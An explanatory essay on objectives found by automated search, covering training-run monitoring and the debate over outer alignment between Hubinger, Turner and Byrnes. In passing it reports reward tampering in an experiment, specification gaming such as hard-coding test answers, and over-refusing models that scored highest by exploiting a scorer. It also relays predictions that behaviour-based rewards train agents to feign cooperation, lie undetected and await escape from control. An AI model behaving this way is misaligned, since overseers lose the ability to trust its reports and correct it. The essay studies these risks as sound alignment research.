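Before the first full run with the discovered loss, the engineer should train several models with the baseline loss, using the same data and logging, to learn what normal readings look like. Loss values under different objectives aren't comparable, so the engineer should also compute a familiar loss, such as DPO's, while training the model with the new one.

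For a preference loss, these readings are the most useful:

| Reading | When to stop or pause |
|---|---|
| Loss and gradient | Stop if either is undefined or infinite, or if the loss is exactly zero on ordinary data |
| Average margin $\rho$ on held-out pairs | Pause if it is still negative when every baseline run has turned positive |
| Log-probability of the chosen response | Pause if it falls further than in any baseline run |
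| Inputs to the loss | Pause if more than about 1% lie outside the range the engineer has checked |
| Length and variety of the model's answers | Pause if either leaves the range of the baseline runs |
| Score on a small set of tasks, from a separate scorer | Stop if it falls clearly below the starting model's |

After DiscoPOP collapsed at high $\beta$, its loss was exactly zero, which looks like perfect training. A program can detect a zero loss within one step and stop the run, and with a recent checkpoint the engineer doesn't have to start again.

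The other readings need interpretation, so most of them should trigger a pause. For example, a strict minimum for accuracy at ordering held-out pairs would have ended DiscoPOP's run, even though its model did well on MT-Bench. During a pause, the engineer can score the current checkpoint on real tasks and decide whether to continue.

In reinforcement learning, the engineer should log the environment's own return, the variety of the agent's actions and the share of network units that always output zero. Logging that share would have revealed the problem in Luo's Pong runs before the final scores. If the rule has a memory, the engineer should also log the size of the numbers stored there.

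The limits have to allow for the number of checks. Ten readings checked 100 times each make 1,000 checks. If the readings are roughly normal and an alarm sounds whenever one falls two standard deviations below the baseline average, a healthy run will set off about 23 alarms on average. At four standard deviations, the average drops to about 0.03. Five baseline runs are too few to place such an extreme limit accurately, so it is more practical to set the limit at three standard deviations and pause only when the same reading is below it at several checks in a row.

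## What outer alignment requires of an objective found by search

A discovered objective can pass all of these tests even though nobody would want a model to optimise it perfectly. Whether that matters depends on what outer alignment means. Hubinger and colleagues defined it in 2019 as agreement between the training objective and what its designers intend, but later writers have disagreed about what must match those intentions. On the optimum reading, an objective is aligned if a model that optimised it perfectly would do what its designers want. On the update reading, an objective is only a source of changes to a network and should be judged by what those changes produce.

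### The optimum reading

Evan Hubinger set out the optimum reading in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020). An objective is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and unlimited data, is intent aligned. A model is intent aligned if it would do nothing people judge harmful while pursuing, without mistakes, the goal that its behaviour reveals. In symbols,

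$$\arg\min_\theta L(\theta)\subseteq\mathcal{A}$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of intent-aligned models. A single bad minimiser is enough for the objective to fail.

The definition is part of a longer argument:

1. If the objective is outer aligned, its optimum is something people want.
2. If the trained model's goal also agrees with the objective, even in situations that training didn't cover, the model has a goal people would accept.
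3. If the model also pursues that goal competently in new situations, its actions will be acceptable too.

Hubinger presents these conditions as sufficient, not necessary, so a model might turn out well without meeting them. An objective that rewards making paperclips fails at the first step, however well the training goes.

This reading suits an engineer who wants an answer before training, because the minimum of a simple loss can be found with algebra. It is harder to apply to agents. A reviewer of Hubinger's post objected that its terms need mathematical definitions, at least in a toy model. Alex Turner points out in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) that an agent's behaviour determines what data it sees. For example, someone who decides never to visit a dentist collects no reward data from a dentist's office, so it is unclear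 what "unlimited data" would contain.

Whether a discovered objective is outer aligned depends on how its designers state their aim. Baikal is outer aligned if they want the correct digit, but not if they want accurate probabilities. DiscoPOP seems to be outer aligned, because its exact minimiser ranks responses correctly even though its initial slope points the wrong way. The best reward found by Singh and colleagues has two different values for a fed agent. The difference hardly affected which reward the search chose, but a perfect optimiser would respond to it. Judging an objective by its optimum can therefore depend on details that the search left almost to chance.

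### What the outer loop never tests

The outer loop ranks candidates by $M(\theta_T(\phi))$, the score of a model after $T$ training steps. Under the optimum reading, outer alignment depends on $\arg\min_\theta L_\phi(\theta)$, which the search never computes. A loss can therefore rank well even if its minimizer is bad, or rank poorly even if its minimizer is good.

Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and the designers want it to be 1. Each step on loss A closes 6.7% of the distance to 2, where that loss has its minimum. Each step on loss B closes 1% of the distance to 1.

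| Training steps | Weight under loss A | Weight under loss B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

A search that scores candidate losses after 10 training steps can keep loss A, whose minimum is wrong, and reject loss B, whose minimum is what the designers want, if A scores better at that point. Loss A works well if the user also stops after 10 steps, but someone who trains longer because it worked so well will push the model toward the wrong minimum.

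More generally, the search tests a preference loss only at the margins that training runs produce, so a good score is little evidence of where the loss has its minimum. Suppose a loss scored well and no training run produced a margin above 200. Adding a deep pit to the loss at a margin of 300 would change none of those runs, so the score would stay the same, but the exact minimiser would move to the bottom of the pit.

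The risk of an isolated region of low loss outside the tested range depends on the form of the objective. A polynomial with eight coefficients can't acquire such a region without changing everywhere else, so its behaviour in the tested range is good evidence of its behaviour elsewhere. Program code can create one with a single "if" statement, and a neural network can produce almost any output outside the range on which the search used it.

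### The update reading

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that the optimum is the wrong thing to examine. He starts from the update in policy-gradient reinforcement learning:

$$\Delta\theta\propto R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

The reward $R$ appears only as a multiplier. The policy doesn't receive it as an input, and nothing in the equation makes the policy represent reward or aim for it. A positive reward makes similar actions more likely in similar situations.

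Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press updates the robot. The updates build on the robot's ability to recognise and pick up rubbish, so Turner expects it to become an agent that seeks out rubbish. If the robot later learns that the button causes updates, it has a reason not to press the button itself, because doing so would turn it into an agent that cares about the button and leaves the rubbish alone.

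Turner argues that although training selects for agents that get high reward, it selects equally for everything that accompanies reward, such as redness when every rewarded object is red. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people, who mostly don't try to maximise it. Some theorems guarantee that a learner reaches the best policy for its reward, but they assume that it tries every possible action at least once, and a real agent that did this would soon destroy itself.

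Turner's second 2022 essay applies this to outer alignment. Designers who follow the optimum reading try to write an objective that captures what they want, then build an agent that cares only about that objective. This gives the agent a reason to look for plans that fool the objective, and Turner is 95% confident that any such objective will have inputs that fool it. He compares the loss to a chisel, which need not look like the statue. Similarly, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs first gives it a treat for lifting its front paws, even though that isn't the goal.

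The thirst penalty works much like that treat. It is part of a reward that no designer would want an agent to optimise for its own sake, yet agents trained on that reward eat more. On the update reading, being unwanted as a goal does not count against the reward, as long as the engineer judges it together with the learner it was found for.

Search also weakens Turner's proposal, in which a trainer chooses each reward based on a theory of what it will teach. In a search, nobody has such a theory. The outer loop keeps whichever objective trained the best-scoring models, and the scores may not reveal what those models learned internally.

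### Replies to Turner

The most common objection is that Turner's argument doesn't apply to every reinforcement-learning algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of them. For example, an agent that plans ahead by predicting reward chooses actions because of the reward it predicts. Turner later added a note limiting his essay to methods without such planning, including PPO. Lu and colleagues and others have searched for losses for methods of that kind, but an engineer searching for a planning agent's reward can't rely on Turner's argument.

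Olli Järviniemi, reviewing the essay, agreed that reward maximisation doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning, but he thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely in practice. A reader of the second essay accepted the comparison of a loss to a chisel, but concluded that if a loss doesn't determine a model's aims, designers have even less control over those aims than the optimum reading suggests.

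In December 2025, Turner reassessed his claims on his website, TurnTrout. He still holds that reward isn't the target by definition and that reward functions don't represent goals. He withdrew one supporting argument from 2022, which was that an agent early in training has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. A language model, however, has read about reward before its reinforcement learning begins. He now considers it more likely that training will produce a model that pursues reward for its own sake, though he still predicts that this won't happen spontaneously.

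His evidence includes an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a model towards changing its own reward function, which it did in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He separates this from specification gaming, where a model finds an unintended way to complete a task, such as writing the expected answers to a program's tests into the code. Specification gaming is common in current models. A discovered objective can encourage specification gaming on either reading, so it is only limited reassurance that a model does not pursue reward for its own sake.

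The two sides have also moved closer together. Turner quotes Hubinger as saying that the biggest mistake in the inner and outer terminology was to presume that an aligned model has to come from an aligned loss, which the model then optimises. Under Hubinger's newer definition, the loss only has to describe the right goal, such as collecting gold coins. Turner imagined a person who watches a robot through a window and rewards it for touching a coin. A fake picture in the window could fool that person, yet the training might still produce a robot that wants coins. In a dialogue that Hubinger accepted as a fair account of his view, the definition does not count the possibility of such a trick as a failure, but designers should worry about it in practice.

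### Where the designers' goal enters

The designers' goal shapes a discovered objective only through the meta-objective $M$, apart from the choice of tasks and of the candidates' form. The optimum reading could therefore also be used to ask whether every $\phi$ that maximised $M$ would train models that do what the designers intend.

Turner's argument is not a reason to skip this check. He denies that a trained network will try to maximise its reward, but the outer loop does pick the candidate with the highest score, regardless of any goals the candidate may have. His warning about graders applies directly, because a candidate that exploits a flaw in the scorer outscores one that does not. The over-refusing models in the study by Chen and colleagues ranked highest this way. A search over a few hundred candidates finds fewer of these exploits than a perfect maximiser would, but the selection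 pressure grows with every candidate the engineer adds.

Turner acknowledges that rewarding the outcome works well for chess, where a program can determine exactly who won. Accuracy on labelled digits is nearly as clear-cut. Because a judge's rating of a conversation is not clear-cut, an engineer who uses one should assume that the judge misread some of the highest-scoring candidates.

The update reading is more useful for the discovered loss itself. Many different losses could have scored equally well, so the meta-objective determines only some of the winner's features. The rest come from the form, the starting code, the tendencies of the language model that wrote it, or luck. By reading the gradient, an engineer can find these features, such as the lighter penalty for long wrong answers in POISE's best algorithm, and decide whether to keep them.

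### What reading the gradient leaves out

One objection is that even a complete account of the gradient doesn't predict how a network will generalise. This is correct, and the reason is visible in the mathematics. Let $f(x)$ be a network's single output on input $x$, and let training take one small step on that input. The output on another input $x'$ then changes by about

$$\Delta f(x')\approx-\eta\,K(x',x)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x)},\qquad K(x',x)=\nabla_\theta f(x')\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x)$$

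The engineer can read the last factor, the slope, from the loss, but $K$ depends on the network and its current weights. Suppose training raises the score for a red door, with a slope of −0.5 and a step size of 0.01. If $K$ is 1 for a blue door and 3 for a red ball, the step raises the blue door's score by 0.005 and the ball's by 0.015. The engineer cannot tell from the loss that the network is learning more about redness than about doors.

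The same formula limits the objection, because its term for the training example itself, $K(x,x)=\lVert\nabla_\theta f(x)\rVert^2$, is never negative. If the slope has the wrong sign on an example, a small step on that example alone can't move its output the right way in any network. A wrong sign is therefore informative, even though the right sign guarantees little. It doesn't prove that training will fail, because steps on other examples can outweigh it, as they may with DiscoPOP.

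An objective may be used to train many models, and a fault in its formula affects all of them, so the formula is worth inspecting. For a single finished model, it is better to inspect the model itself, since that is what people will use and only tests on it could reveal whether it follows doors or redness.

Inspecting models also has limits. Turner notes that different motives can produce identical behaviour, and that a model's written reasoning doesn't establish which motive it has. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may care about reward itself or want it for some further purpose. It may also be repeating a phrase from its training text, or using "reward" loosely to mean doing well.

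A third objection, supported by good evidence, is that hand-written objectives aren't faithful statements of a goal either. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* describes how experts usually write rewards by adjusting them until an agent learns faster and does better on the real measure of success, which is a search done by hand. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applied eight simple checks to reward functions from leading publications on self-driving cars and found near-universal flaws.

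A faithful statement of what the designer wants may not exist. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, not on history, and *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* proves that some tasks have no Markov reward that captures them. For example, suppose an agent passes through states X and Y and goes left or right in each, and its choices don't affect which state comes next. The designer accepts "left in both" and "right in both" but not a mixture. For "left in both" to beat "left in X, right in Y", left must earn more than right in Y. For "right in both" to beat "right in X, left in Y", right must earn more than left in Y, so no Markov reward can satisfy both conditions.

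This objection rules out rejecting a discovered objective merely because it doesn't state the designers' goal. A loss with a derivation still has an advantage, because it comes with a reason for each term. The fair course is to apply the same checks to both kinds of objective.

### Byrnes on evolution and the brain

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, doubts that automated search will do most of the design work for artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he argues that automated design suits algorithms that need little computation to run but are too complicated for people to write. An image classifier fits this description, but a learning algorithm can take weeks to run and rests on a few simple principles. Byrnes therefore expects people to write the learning algorithm and then add their own reward function,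 starting with whatever is easy and improving it by trial and error. He thinks it unlikely that a search will produce the learning algorithm and the reward together as a single system that nobody understands.

He does find it plausible that developers will use smaller searches, in which an outer loop adjusts settings within an algorithm that people designed and can read. Short evolved formulas such as Baikal fit that description reasonably well.

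As evidence for his view, Byrnes said that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm, and that he knew of no from-scratch search for one that had led to state-of-the-art results. DiscoRL's reported results have since weakened that evidence. DiscoRL does much more than adjust settings, but it doesn't design a learner from scratch, because people still designed the agent and the meta-network.

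Byrnes uses the brain as his comparison for rewards. Evolution supplied innate drives, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for food when hungry, and the rest is learned within a lifetime. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a more general version of this arrangement, in which a slow outer loss tied to real outcomes, such as death or bankruptcy, trains and constrains a faster inner loss that can be wrong.

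In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes writes that nobody knows which reward would make a powerful agent care about people. He takes human drives as evidence that a suitable reward exists, since they lead to compassion at least some of the time. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* suggests that evolution gave the brain many specific training signals, and says AI research has explored such signals much less than network designs or learning rules.

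Evolution selected for reproduction but also produced compassion, so a commissioned search can find an objective with good effects that its score didn't measure. But evolution also produced spite, and selecting for reproduction didn't guarantee compassion. Byrnes wants researchers to work out how the human reward produces compassion, rather than hope that a search will produce it.

Two of his other arguments also apply to meta-objectives. The first is that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught, because the reward function can respond only to lies it detects. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he also predicts that any reward based only on visible behaviour will eventually train powerful agents to look cooperative while they wait for a chance to escape control. An outer loop that scores only visible behaviour has the same problem, because it gives equal scores to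 objectives that train honest models and objectives that train models to lie without being detected.

Byrnes also argues that long training can fit an agent's desires so closely to the reward that the agent exploits the reward's errors. Stopping sooner limits this, but then the agent's desires depend on the order in which it happened to learn things. He considers a simple cut-off too crude a remedy. A search that scores short runs relies on such a cut-off, as loss A does in the example above, even though no one chose the cut-off for safety.

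Readers have questioned how much the reward function matters. Byrnes contrasts people, who learn to drive quickly, with the years of work behind self-driving cars. One reader replied that evolution had already trained human sight and movement, and that engineers had spent a century fitting roads to human drivers, so better reward functions probably explain little of the gap. A comment under *Reward Function Design* argues that if designers could write down the right motivation perfectly, they could give it straight to the agent's planner and wouldn't need a reward function.

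### When an AI system writes the objective

*The Reward Problem*, a workshop paper, argues that people should stop designing reward functions by hand. It appeals to the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computing power have tended to beat methods built on human knowledge. Byrnes wants almost the opposite, a research field in which people learn to design rewards well. He complains that most reinforcement learning researchers, including those who expect to build AGI within 10 or 20 years, have hardly thought about which reward to use.

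Current practice falls between these positions. One reader of Byrnes's 2025 post pointed out that language model developers already write a specification or constitution describing how the model should behave, and have another language model turn it into a training signal. The reader added that researchers mostly study how the existing signals work and seldom try different ones.

Chen and colleagues went further by letting AI agents choose the loss as well as the data, except when the model being trained was an early Claude Opus 4.8. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* urges caution about such work when people can't easily check the results.

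The disagreement matters most when an AI system writes the meta-objective too. If it writes only candidate losses, people still choose the score that represents the designers' goal, and a poor loss can be rejected for scoring badly. If it also writes the score, a misunderstanding of the goal can affect both the loss and the score that should expose the error. Repeating the search wouldn't reveal the error, because every run would use the same score. People would need at least one test that the AI system had neither written nor seen.
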